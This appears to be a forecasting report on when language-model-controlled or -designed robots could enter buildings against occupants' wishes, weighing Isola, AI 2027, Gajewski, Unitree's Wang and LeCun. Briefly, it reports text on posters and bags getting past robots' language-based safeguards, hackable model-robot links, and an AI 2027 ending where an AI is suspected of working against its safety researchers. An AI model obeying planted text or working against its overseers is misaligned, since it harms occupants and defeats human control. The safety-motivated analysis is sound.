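# Timelines for language models that control or design general-purpose robots

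## What is being forecast

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces the words that come next. The most capable ones, called frontier models, also take in images and write computer code. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models on text, images and code, not specifically for robots, but researchers have spent several years connecting them to robots. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the computer scientist Isola (2026) argues that we should now take seriously the idea that they could soon be competent at using robots in general.

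The forecast is for when a system driven by a language model could operate, or design, a general-purpose robot able to enter a building against the will of the people inside. Entry is a demanding but convenient test because it requires most of the abilities a general-purpose robot needs, in a single episode whose outcome anyone can check. A factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, an example from the research institute Epoch AI, needs almost none of these abilities because engineers program each movement and arrange the surroundings to suit it. In an unfamiliar building, nobody has arranged the surroundings for the robot, and the occupants may try to stop it.

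### From text to action

A language model on its own only outputs text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as instructions. A programmer gives the model written descriptions of tools, such as a web search or a calculator. The model outputs a call to one of them, the software runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Isola argues that a robot can be one of these tools.

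The tool list in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows how short such a list can be. Each tool has a name, a set of arguments and a plain-language description. An agent that moves the robot arm unaided has three tools. An agent that can also call a separate network that has learned robot skills gets two more, one to run that network and one to retrieve a saved demonstration. A movement tool returns the robot's final state and some camera images. If the agent sends several movements as one sequence, it gets no images between them, so it cannot correct a slip partway through.

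The software that ties all this together is the harness. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, define it as the loop connecting observations and instructions to planning, tool use, movement and feedback. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) puts one turn of the loop formally. In slightly simplified notation:

a(t) = π( G, O(t), h(t) )

Here G is the task instruction, O(t) the current camera view, h(t) the history of the exchange so far, π the model, and a(t) the numerical command it outputs, such as a position for the robot's hand. The robot carries out a(t), the cameras supply a new view, and the next turn begins.

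### Plan, target and joint command

Robot control has three levels. Suppose a robot has to fetch something from a drawer. The task plan is the list of steps: go to the drawer, pull the handle, check that the drawer is open, take the object. The motion target is a position and angle in space, such as those the hand needs to grip the handle. The joint command is the set of joint angles or turning forces (torques) that the motors must produce to put the hand there.

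Roboticists call the hand, gripper or tool at the end of an arm the end-effector. Getting from a motion target to joint commands takes a calculation known as inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths L₁ and L₂, joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ place the end-effector at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Inverse kinematics runs this backwards, from a desired x and y to the angles. The elbow angle follows from

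cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁ L₂)

If the right-hand side falls outside the range from −1 to 1, the point is out of reach. Otherwise the elbow can usually bend either way, and the software has to choose. Real arms have more joints, commonly six or seven, and the calculation must also cover the hand's orientation, but ordinary software handles it routinely. However, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Agentic Robots* that collision avoidance and task completion must be checked separately.

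A legged robot is harder to control than a bolted-down arm because it falls over unless something corrects its joints many times a second. Frontier models are far too slow to do this, so they usually rely on a pretrained controller, a separate network or program that turns a simple command such as "walk forward" into coordinated joint movements. In experiments at Anthropic described in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the model steered a four-legged robot by sending the controller a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. Such controllers are widely available for commercial four-legged robots.

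For robot arms, the nearest equivalent is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers take a network that already relates images to language and train it further on recordings of robot movements, until it can turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion. A frontier model without a VLA to supply this physical skill has to write out its movements as numbers in text.

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) sorts these arrangements by what the frontier model emits and how that output reaches the motors. The main possibilities run from the most help to the least:

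| The frontier model outputs | What turns the output into movement |
|---|---|
| A short instruction in words | A VLA |
| A speed and a direction | A pretrained walking controller |
| A program | A fixed set of robot functions that the program calls |
| Conditions that the motion must meet | A solver that searches for a suitable path |
| A position for the end-effector | Inverse kinematics, then the motors' own controllers |
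| Joint angles | The motors' own controllers |
| Motor torques | Nothing further |

Direct control means that the frontier model itself chooses the robot's movements, but the term covers several rows of this table. In *AgentRoboCritic* the term includes end-effector positions, joint angles, gripper openings and short preset motions. Berman and colleagues use it for torques on legged robots and small hand movements on robot arms. They also found that the same model can look weak or strong depending on the interface it is given, so a report that a model "controlled a robot" means little unless the reader knows the interface. In Anthropic's Project Fetch experiments, for example, Claude programmed a robot dog, but none of the tasks involved low-level control.

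It seems right for the forecast to let the language model use whatever software the robot would normally carry. Someone who wanted a robot to walk up a path would use an existing walking controller rather than have a language model compute the torques. Including this software makes the forecast date earlier, perhaps by years, than it would be if the model were tested alone.

A person can also control the robot remotely in place of the model. This is called teleoperation, and it is used in products as well as laboratories. The newspaper Deccan Herald described a $20,000 home robot from 1X Technologies with limited autonomy, which company employees would supplement by remote control while teaching the robot new tasks. A video of a robot doing something clever may therefore not show whether a person or software was choosing the movements.

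### Two routes to the event

A language model could run a robot that somebody already makes, or it could design a new one.

Isola's essay makes the clearest case that language models could control existing robots. At present, he writes, most robot intelligence runs on the machine itself, on a model that engineers customise for each type of body, which makes deployment slow and deliberate. A frontier model runs in a data centre and is not tuned to any one body. The robot's maker would only have to open its sensors and motors to outside software, so that the robot could send images to the model and receive commands. Every robot with an internet connection would then be a potential tool for the model. This argument concerns how fast the ability would spread once it existed. Isola grants that robots under language-model control still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that slow inference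 and slow connections delay each command. He suspects that these limits can be overcome, but gives no date.

A model that designs robots would have to specify a body, choose the motors, sensors and battery, draw the parts, simulate the whole robot, and revise the design after people or machines had built and tested it. The finished robot would still need something to control it, so designing a robot involves most of the problems of controlling one. A designer can partly avoid these problems by choosing a body that is easy to control, such as one with wheels instead of legs, but the more closely a body fits one job, the less general-purpose it is.

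Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, consider an extreme case in which robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. The design route does not require this, since a workshop could cut the parts and people could bolt them together from the model's drawings. A borderline case is a model that trains a new walking controller for a robot it did not design, as Berman and colleagues had several models do. This report counts that as control because only the software is new.

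### What entry requires

Entering a building requires several general capacities. The robot has to cross whatever terrain leads to the site. It has to recognise an entrance from camera images, tell which part of it moves, and open the door, by force if necessary. Inside, it has to navigate rooms without a map. Throughout, it has to detect its errors and recover from them, and its battery has to last.

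These capacities are at different stages of development, though a robot may need all of them to get through a single doorway. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, rank robot work on a scale from 0 to 4. In July 2025 they judged moving about in the open world (Level 2) to be in early production, basic handling of objects (Level 3) in early pilots, and delicate tasks that depend on a sense of force (Level 4) still in research.

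A task with several steps is also less reliable than any single step. Suppose a robot must reach the site, recognise the entrance, deal with the door, find its way and keep its power, and each step independently succeeds 90% of the time. All five then succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the robot notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 95%. This is optimistic, because whatever caused the first failure is usually still there on the second attempt, and some failures, such as a fall or a flat battery, allow no retry. Still, error recovery may matter more than refining any one skill.

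The kind of error also matters. Qin and colleagues observe that a drawer task can fail because the robot lacks good evidence about the handle, because the steps are in the wrong order, or because the grasp is not feasible, and that each failure calls for a different repair. The same is true of doors, and in both tasks a better planner would not stop the robot's hand from slipping.

Fire and rescue robots need the same capacities as intruding robots. A machine that searches a burning house must cross rough ground, find a way in when nobody can open the door, move through smoke-filled rooms it has never seen, and keep going. Riehle, summarising a report by the European police agency Europol, lists search and rescue and bomb disposal among the present uses of police robots and similar systems. He gives their limits as restricted autonomy, specialisation in particular tasks, short battery life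 and dependence on industrial suppliers. The first three also limit intruding robots. Progress in rescue robotics is therefore evidence about robots' ability to enter buildings.

### Four grades of success

"Able to get into a building" could mean a single lucky take on film or a dependable skill, and forecasts for the two could differ by a decade. A yardstick with four grades keeps them apart:

1. A staged demonstration. A robot opens or passes an entrance that the organisers have chosen and prepared. A person may control it.
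2. Reliable entry to unfamiliar buildings. The system succeeds in the large majority of attempts, at buildings that nobody has prepared or mapped for it. A person may still help.
3. Reliable entry to unfamiliar buildings without human help, from the start of the attempt to the end.
4. The same unaided entry with a machine that the system designed. Who makes the parts is left open.

Suppose a company shows a robot opening a door and stepping through while an operator in the next room moves its arms by remote control. The robot meets the first grade. The demonstration is real evidence that its motors, hand and balance are good enough for that door. The robot does not meet the second grade, because success at one chosen door is little evidence that it would succeed elsewhere. It does not meet the third either, because a person did the seeing, planning and correcting. If a frontier model replaced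 the operator, the same film would be much stronger evidence about control, but it would still be a staged demonstration until the system had done the same in unfamiliar buildings.

Two other robotics scales define their upper levels by commercial value. Epoch AI's runs from severe limits in the laboratory, through pilots of restricted scope, to commercial deployment with proven economic value. Knuhtsen and colleagues base their levels on commercial viability rather than on what is possible. They recount that picking robots in warehouses eventually reached 99% success and that this was often not enough to make them profitable. Entry does not have to be profitable. A robot could be too slow, too costly or too clumsy to sell and still get through many doors, so the second grade could arrive before robots of similar skill are commercially viable.

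### Capability, willingness and occurrence

The yardstick measures only what a system can do, not whether the system would comply with a request to do it or whether anyone will ever use it that way.

Developers train frontier models to refuse harmful requests, so a model able to enter a building might decline to. Such a refusal offers some protection but doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. It is also uncertain how well this training holds once a model controls a robot. Alt and colleagues cite trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags got past language-based safeguards. They add that models that identify a risk in the abstract have failed to act safely in concrete situations. Isola notes that the link between model and robot could be open to hacking, in which case the owner's wishes would not determine what the robot does either.

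For a robot break-in to occur, a person or system must also have a motive, access to a suitable robot, and no easier way in. Human burglars cost little to hire and already know how to get through doors. The capability could exist for years before anyone used it for a break-in, and fire brigades might use it every week during that time.

No published forecast seems to address exactly this event, but some work covers related ones. Europol's report describes a 2035 in which police deal with crimes by robots, and Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* highlights the report's scenario of criminals hijacking drones, vehicles and humanoids. Hart (2025) notes in *The Verge* that Europol presents the report more as foresight than as a firm prediction. *2035's biggest A.I. threat is already here* (Wells, 2020) covers an earlier exercise that rated 18 criminal and other threats from AI over fifteen years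 by harm, profit, achievability and ease of defeat. The exercise ranked the threats by concern but did not estimate when each would occur.

Prediction platforms give dates for other robot capabilities, but these don't apply directly to building entry. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which opened in June 2024, expected a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's nappy in July 2041. The site's estimate for a "reliable and general household robot" was August 2032. The estimates are nine years apart even though both questions describe a capable home robot, but only 18 and 53 people respectively had given forecasts. A household robot has to be gentle, safe around children and good at dozens of chores. An intruding robot needs none of that, which argues for an earlier date. However, it may take longer to develop because it can't spend months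 learning one home or rely on owners to clear the floor and open the door, as a household robot can.

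## The case for a few years

If either of two arguments is right, the abilities needed for entry are only a few years away. The first is that frontier models will soon be good at operating existing robots. The second is that AI will automate research, including research on robots. The arguments are largely independent, because a model could become a good robot operator without speeding up research, and automated researchers could build excellent robots that run on some other kind of software.

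### Frontier models operating existing robots

In his essay of September 2026, Isola relies on four premises:

1. Frontier models are becoming competent at controlling robots.
2. The same model can control many kinds of robot without special training for each.
3. Existing robots have good enough bodies.
4. Makers can give the ability to robots already in use through a software update.

If all four hold, robots in general will improve as fast as frontier models do, instead of at the slower pace of robotics.

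The premise about competence contradicts what Isola describes as a common view, that language models might help with high-level planning but were not ready for full control. Researchers argued that the models responded too slowly for a moving world, were bad at spatial reasoning, and had a weak grasp of physical cause and effect. Isola thinks newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are starting to overcome these limits. He points to recent demonstrations by Anthropic, Waddle Labs and Robocurve, but accepts that the debate continues.

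Slowness may be the hardest of the three to fix. Better training can improve a model's spatial and physical understanding, but a frontier model often gets better answers by working through a problem for longer. Isola concedes that the delay is still a limit. It matters less for entry than for catching a ball, because a closed door stays where it is and a pretrained controller keeps a legged robot upright while the model works out what to do. The delay would matter most if an occupant stepped in and the robot had to react.

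Isola also concedes that a robot controlled by a language model may be less reliable than one running established software, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This objection applies more to using such robots in hospitals than to the forecast. The yardstick is demanding, but it counts a system as reliable if it gets into the large majority of buildings, even if it causes minor damage in each.

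Isola suggests that a model might control a car as easily as a factory arm. The best evidence for this comes from human operators. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay that argues against very fast progress, observed that people get good at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. A sufficiently general model should manage the same, though people start with a lifetime's practice at using their own hands. The frontier model needs no tuning for each body, but engineers usually train the walking controller underneath it for one particular body, and a very different body needs a new controller. Using one model across many bodies is therefore most plausible for machines with simple controls, such as cars, and for commercial robots that come with a controller.

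Isola thinks robots would need no new sensors, motors or onboard processors, although better hardware would still help. The same reader also supports him here, recalling a video, probably ten or more years old, of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house. The reader said they were no expert and had forgotten the details, but if a skilled person can do a task with a robot by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for that task.

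The main objection to this premise is that robot hands are weaker and less sensitive than human hands. Inference Magazine quotes a comparison in which an average man can lift at least 20 kg in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kg and the Shadow dexterous hand only 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, whereas one of the robot hands in the comparison is advertised as having 17 tactile sensors. These examples are ageing, and The Economist, in a 2026 article republished by Hindustan Times, judged that the top robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the paper that robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones, which can easily find a single grain of sand. Entering a building rarely requires that sensitivity, so poor touch matters less for this forecast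 than it would for a forecast of robots that can do every human job.

The last premise, about software updates, depends on how language models differ from the software that gives robots their abilities now. Robotics researchers are still pursuing several kinds of software, including world models, which are learned models that predict how a scene will change. None of these has the data centres and services that companies have built for language models. A frontier model already has them, so a new version could improve every connected robot at once. The forecast would hardly change if makers refused to open their robots to outside software or owners refused permission, because the yardstick is whether a system can enter buildings, and one robot with a willing owner is enough to test that.

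The argument therefore depends mostly on whether frontier models can control a robot well enough. If they cannot, the other premises only describe how fast a poor ability would spread. Isola gives no date by which the models will control a robot well.

### A robot that assembles its siblings

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in the Economist article that in less than two years, so by about autumn 2028, a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself.

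Gajewski and Isola expect the physical skill to come from different kinds of model. In Isola's account, the frontier model controls the robot directly. The Economist's version of the optimistic case supposes that the specialist AI models that drive robots can repeat the recent advances of language models. Gajewski himself argues that by the time a robot can reliably perform individual acts of dexterity, it will already have access to an AI clever enough to chain them into complex tasks. If so, planning is close to solved and robots lack only dependable physical skills.

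A lot depends on how reliable the robots must be. Suppose assembling a robot takes 200 operations and any failure spoils the result. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, the whole assembly succeeds 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% per operation, it succeeds 82% of the time. Inspection and second attempts would improve both figures, but robots would still need a much lower error rate than an impressive video requires. The Economist similarly says that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

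It is also doubtful whether robot models can repeat the advances of language models on this schedule. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, and no comparable stock of robot movements exists. William Shi, who heads the European operations of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told The Economist that every robotics company faces this shortage. AgiBot has built a 3,000-square-metre site where remote-controlled robots practise tasks in mock rooms, including a convenience store. Another Californian robotics executive estimated that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video. If that is right, the shortage could end soon after companies put enough robots to work. But somebody has to want those robots first, or pay people to operate them remotely while they learn. The need for data is compatible with a timeline of a few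 years but makes two years look optimistic. Gajewski also runs a company that benefits from optimism about robots.

Even if he is right, success at assembly would only partly predict success at entry. A robot at a workbench, like a welding arm in a car factory, handles known parts in a prepared place. Entry requires less precise movements, but the robot can't count on that preparation. A system that can assemble a robot also may not be able to design one.

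### AI that automates research

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe month by month how automated research could lead to capable robots. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over the work of improving AI. Late in 2027 the story splits. In the "race" ending the company carries on using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them, and in the "slowdown" ending it steps back to build a safer one. The main dates for robots are these:

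| Date in the scenario | Ending | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Both | An AI does the work of the best human coders, faster and more cheaply |
| August 2027 | Both | An AI does the same for all the mental work of AI research |
| December 2027 | Race | Superintelligence: an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | AIs design new robots at superhuman speed |
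| April 2028 | Slowdown | Superintelligence |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | New robots match or exceed human dexterity in most types of movement |
| Mid-2028 | Slowdown | Projected output of a million robots a month, of all the new kinds together |
| End of 2028 | Race | Output of a million robots a month |

In May 2028 a robot also passes the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. This is close to reliable entry without human help, except that the householder presumably isn't trying to keep the robot out. The robots in *AI 2027* take their orders from large AIs in data centres and fall back on smaller onboard AIs when they lose the connection. This is much like Isola's arrangement, but with far more capable models and new bodies.

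General-purpose robots will arrive within a few years only if AI automates research on schedule, that ability carries over to physical machines with little testing, and factories convert quickly.

#### The pace of automation

Kokotajlo and colleagues have never been certain of the schedule, and wrote that the developments of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the coding milestone, for example, was 2030.

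Kokotajlo and Lifland now track a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and a third forecaster estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, and in early 2028 at 60%.

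They also have a simple calculation that does not depend on the scenario. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, so that u = 1 means no help at all. They assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts u at 2 today, the doubling time of u − 1 at five months, and the value that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

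which points to the spring of 2028. Estimates of the present speed-up vary a lot. The research organisation METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it considered too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4 on average. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13. So a large disagreement about the present moves this forecast by a year or less. The assumption that the doubling continues matters more.

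The forecasters did not publish a new date for robots. If progress since the scenario's publication in April 2025 runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, its dexterous robots would arrive in about May 2029 instead of May 2028. At 60%, they would arrive in mid-2030. These dates are rough because software and factory delays need not be proportional. The forecasters also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would add to the delay.

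More importantly, the scenario's good record so far comes from the predictions its authors have been able to check, which are about coding, computing power and revenue. Most of its predictions about robots are for 2028 and later. The record makes automated research more believable, but it doesn't show that automated researchers could build good robots in a few months.

#### From research to robots

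In a note on the events of February 2028 in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the AIs still need real-world experiments, but far fewer than human experts would. One reason is that the AIs have developed excellent simulations and ways of transferring skills from simulation to physical robots. The other is that companies such as Tesla have by then produced large fleets of robots, which supply more data than researchers have ever had.

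Inference Magazine disputes that this would be enough. A language model can practise mathematics inside a computer, where a failed attempt wastes little time or money. A robot's attempts take longer and may break something. Google once kept a room full of robot arms practising around the clock, but later closed it. Automated researchers could build better simulations and invent methods that let robots learn more from each attempt, but they would still have to test their ideas on physical robots. Improvements to an AI researcher can be tested entirely on a computer, so fast progress in AI research need not mean equally fast progress in robotics.

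Simulation avoids some of this testing, but only where it resembles reality closely enough. Where it doesn't, robots run into what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot performs the routine it learned in simulation as if blindfolded, and falls when it meets a kerb that the simulation left out. Programmers can add kerbs, and world models can generate messier scenes than anyone would program by hand. But world models do badly on situations outside their training data, as The Economist notes, so someone still has to collect real-world data.

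Better software would also not improve the robot's body. Inference Magazine illustrates the hardware research still needed with projects from a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. One group is developing an electronic skin with a material that conducts more electricity the harder something presses on it. Others are working on artificial muscles, because electric motors are weak for their weight and work badly at small sizes. Others are trying to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets. An AI could suggest where to put the sensors in a skin, but a month of hard use would test the skin much better than a simulation. The magazine concludes that AI would reduce the number of design cycles but not eliminate them, and that progress would then depend on how quickly researchers could make and test prototypes.

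Suppose a robotics programme would take human researchers ten years, three of them spent building and testing machines. If AIs do everything else fifty times faster, the other seven years shrink to about seven weeks, but the programme still takes more than three years. If the AIs also need only half as much building and testing, it takes a little over a year and a half. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superhuman design starts in February 2028 and the robots are dexterous by May. To fit into those three months, the programme in this example would have to cut building and testing from three years to about six weeks.

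A large fleet could save time by running many tests at once, but some tests can't be split across robots. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A rig that bends a wire once a second needs about 230 days to check this, regardless of who designed the wire. A faster rig would finish sooner, but faster bending may wear the wire differently.

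The physical-testing objection seems strong against the three months in *AI 2027* but weaker against the forecast about entry. Inference Magazine is asking whether robots could do all human physical work, which requires far better hands and endurance than getting into a building does. The AIs also may not need new robots at all. The reader who commented on remote control mainly meant that an AI that emerged from an explosion in AI research should be at least as good as a person at piloting an existing robot, without first spending years on robot research. Another reader, who agreed with the essay, expected existing robots to be too few and too poor at first to replace people in most tasks, so people would have to help build the factories and do the research until robots could take over. That would delay a robot economy by years, but it would not necessarily delay the first time an AI gets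 a single robot into a building.

#### Factories

The scenario's factories matter least here, because a shortage of robots would limit how often robots entered buildings, not whether one could. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, AIs direct the conversion and tell each worker where to fit each part, and output reaches a million robots a month. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give a much lower figure for humanoids, with 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and the scenario's million includes other kinds of robot.

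### What the arguments imply for entry

None of these authors had the building-entry yardstick in mind, so the dates below are inferences from what they wrote.

| | Staged demonstration | Reliable entry to unfamiliar buildings | The same without human help | The same with a machine the system designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isola | Now or soon, with a frontier model in control | Possibly soon, with a person helping when the model is too slow | Once delay and reliability improve; no date | Nothing directly |
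| Gajewski | By late 2028 | Around late 2028, if skill at a workbench carries over | About the same time | Assembly by late 2028, but not design |
| *AI 2027*, as published | Before May 2028 | By May 2028 | By May 2028 | By May 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, at 60–75% speed | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | 2029 to 2030 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Inference Magazine's objection | No delay | Little delay | Some delay, if entry needs better hands or bodies | The longest delay, from building and testing prototypes |

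The staged demonstration hardly depends on any of this, since a person may control the robot. *AI 2027* is unusual in that unaided entry and entry with a machine of the system's own design arrive together, because AIs design all of its capable robots. If Isola is right, a frontier model could get an existing robot into unfamiliar buildings years before any AI designed a better one.

The case for reliable entry with an existing robot depends mostly on the premise that a frontier model will learn to operate the robot about as well as a skilled person can by remote control. That premise would be enough for Isola's argument. Most of the argument from automated research would also hold, since the AIs could begin with robots already on sale. For machines that the system designs, more depends on how much physical testing good simulations can replace.

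The remote-control comparison also suggests a way to test whether the AI or the robots' bodies must improve first. Researchers could ask skilled operators to steer today's robots into buildings the operators have never seen. If the robots usually got in, the remaining problem would be to build an AI as good as the operators, and the few-years case would look strong. If they usually failed, better software would not be enough, because the robots' bodies would have to improve first.

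## The case for a decade or longer

People who expect a long wait disagree about why. Some think that present methods of teaching robots work but improve slowly, because data from physical robots is scarce and reliability is hard to achieve. Others think the methods are wrong, so more data and money will achieve little until somebody invents better ones. A year of steadily better results should lead people who think progress is merely slow to shorten their estimates, while those who think the methods are wrong would expect the improvement to stop well short of general skill.

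Most people who predict timelines of a decade or longer are thinking of robots that do useful work in homes and factories. Only some of their arguments also apply to a robot that just has to get into a building.

### Slow progress with sound methods

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chief executive of Unitree, a Chinese company that makes more robot dogs than any other and ranks second in humanoids. In August 2026, he told a conference in Beijing that a "ChatGPT moment" for robots was two to three years away at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest, which puts it between 2028 and 2036 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, Fortune).

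Wang defined the breakthrough as robots completing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, following only spoken or typed instructions, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). If this means that a robot can dependably do four kinds of task out of five, then entry depends on whether handling doors is one of the four. If it means that a robot succeeds at any given task four times in five, then reliable entry is further off, because a robot that met the definition would complete five tasks in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

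One reason Wang gave for caution is that a model with enough training data can succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed scene, but considerably less often when the objects or surroundings change (RTP, *Robôs humanóides devem atingir "momento ChatGPT" em "dois a dez anos"*). Unitree also has to retrain its robots for every new task. The robots tend to fail at the end of a movement, when the hand has almost reached the object but the robot can't sense and correct the last small error. Global Times reported that Wang considers this the biggest bottleneck in the field worldwide.

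Both problems apply to entering an unfamiliar building. The surroundings are new, and a hand that misses the door handle by a centimetre doesn't open the door. But a door handle is large and fixed in place, so it is an easier target than most things in a kitchen.

Wang has since become much more optimistic. At an industry fair in Shanghai in mid-October, he said that the turning point could come within a year or two, and that his biggest mistake of the past decade had been not believing in AI enough. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) quotes him crediting OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was trying on all kinds of robots with results he called "very good". Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026) reports that he gave a range of one to three years on 22 October.

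Wang's August range is therefore no longer his forecast, though people will probably keep quoting it. A year earlier he had said one to five years, but for an easier test, in which a robot hands a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*). The main change between August and October 2026 was the release of a new frontier model. This weakly supports Isola's argument that such models will soon operate existing robots well. The support is weak because Wang sells robots, the reports of his speeches give no success rates, and the main obstacle he named in October, matching AI models' inputs and outputs to a physical robot, was the same one he had named in August.

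Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), which is based on interviews with many roboticists, predicts that the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades to solve. One reason is that acrobatics are a poor guide to useful skill. A dancing robot has to predict only how its own body will move, because the floor stays still, whereas a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up. The company Physical Intelligence completed most of a list of household challenges within four months, but its robot had practised each task many times, succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took at least four times as long as a person.

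The article also argues that turning a working demonstration into a product takes years. It quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, who wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. Developers spend part of that time discovering situations missing from the demonstration, such as a strange latch or a dark porch. This work is also necessary for a robot to enter unfamiliar buildings reliably. Developers spend the rest of the time on cost, servicing, supply and permission, but very little of that work is necessary for entry.

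Several other reasons for delay apply only to daily work. In NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*, John Black of Brain Corp, which makes software for cleaning robots, says the new robot models are "nowhere close" to the required safety levels because nobody can fully see why they act as they do. That is a good reason not to put such a robot next to factory staff, but it doesn't prevent the robot from getting through a door. Understanding AI cites an estimate that one popular Unitree humanoid can work for only five to fifteen minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. A warehouse could hardly use such a robot, but fifteen minutes might be enough for a short entry.

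The case for a decade or longer is weakest when the milestone is a single success. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. This is a good reason to distrust videos, but it also shows that a robot needs little skill to succeed once. A robot with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

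### Objections to the methods themselves

#### LeCun on learning from text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has left Meta and is starting a company to pursue a different approach. MIT Technology Review reported his remark in October, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises its article.

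Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes him as writing that by the age of four, a child has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The Mainstream (2026) quotes him as saying that the success of humanoid companies depends on significant progress towards "world model planning type architectures".

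The difference between such a planner and a VLA is fairly simple. A VLA outputs a movement like those in its training recordings. A planner uses a world model f to predict what each possible action would do:

predicted next state = f( current state, action )

The planner applies f repeatedly to predict the result of a sequence of actions, compares many sequences, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If a door sticks in a way that no training recording contains, the planner can still compare a harder push with a lower one, provided that f predicts sticking doors reasonably well. A vision-language-action model (VLA) depends on the right movement resembling one it has learned.

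If LeCun is right, the objection applies to every grade except the staged demonstration, because a robot in an unfamiliar building has to deal with the unexpected. But his comparison with a child is weaker than it seems, because one moment of a child's vision is nearly identical to the next, so 50 times more data does not mean 50 times more information. Frontier models now also learn from images, and they have some physical ability that would not be expected from his argument. OpenAI's Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times. Painting is an easy test, though, because the canvas stays still and a bad stroke does little harm.

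Robot companies are also already working on world models, the remedy LeCun proposes. *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says* (Baptista, Park and Chen) reports that Unitree spends more money and staff time on them than on anything else. LeCun's remarks set a condition for success but give no date, so he could be right about what robots need even if the wait is short.

#### Hurst on more data

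Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move bins for customers, expects robots to need ten years before they do useful work in homes, according to Newsroom America. The outlet reports that he called it fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data is the answer. It also reports that today's most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

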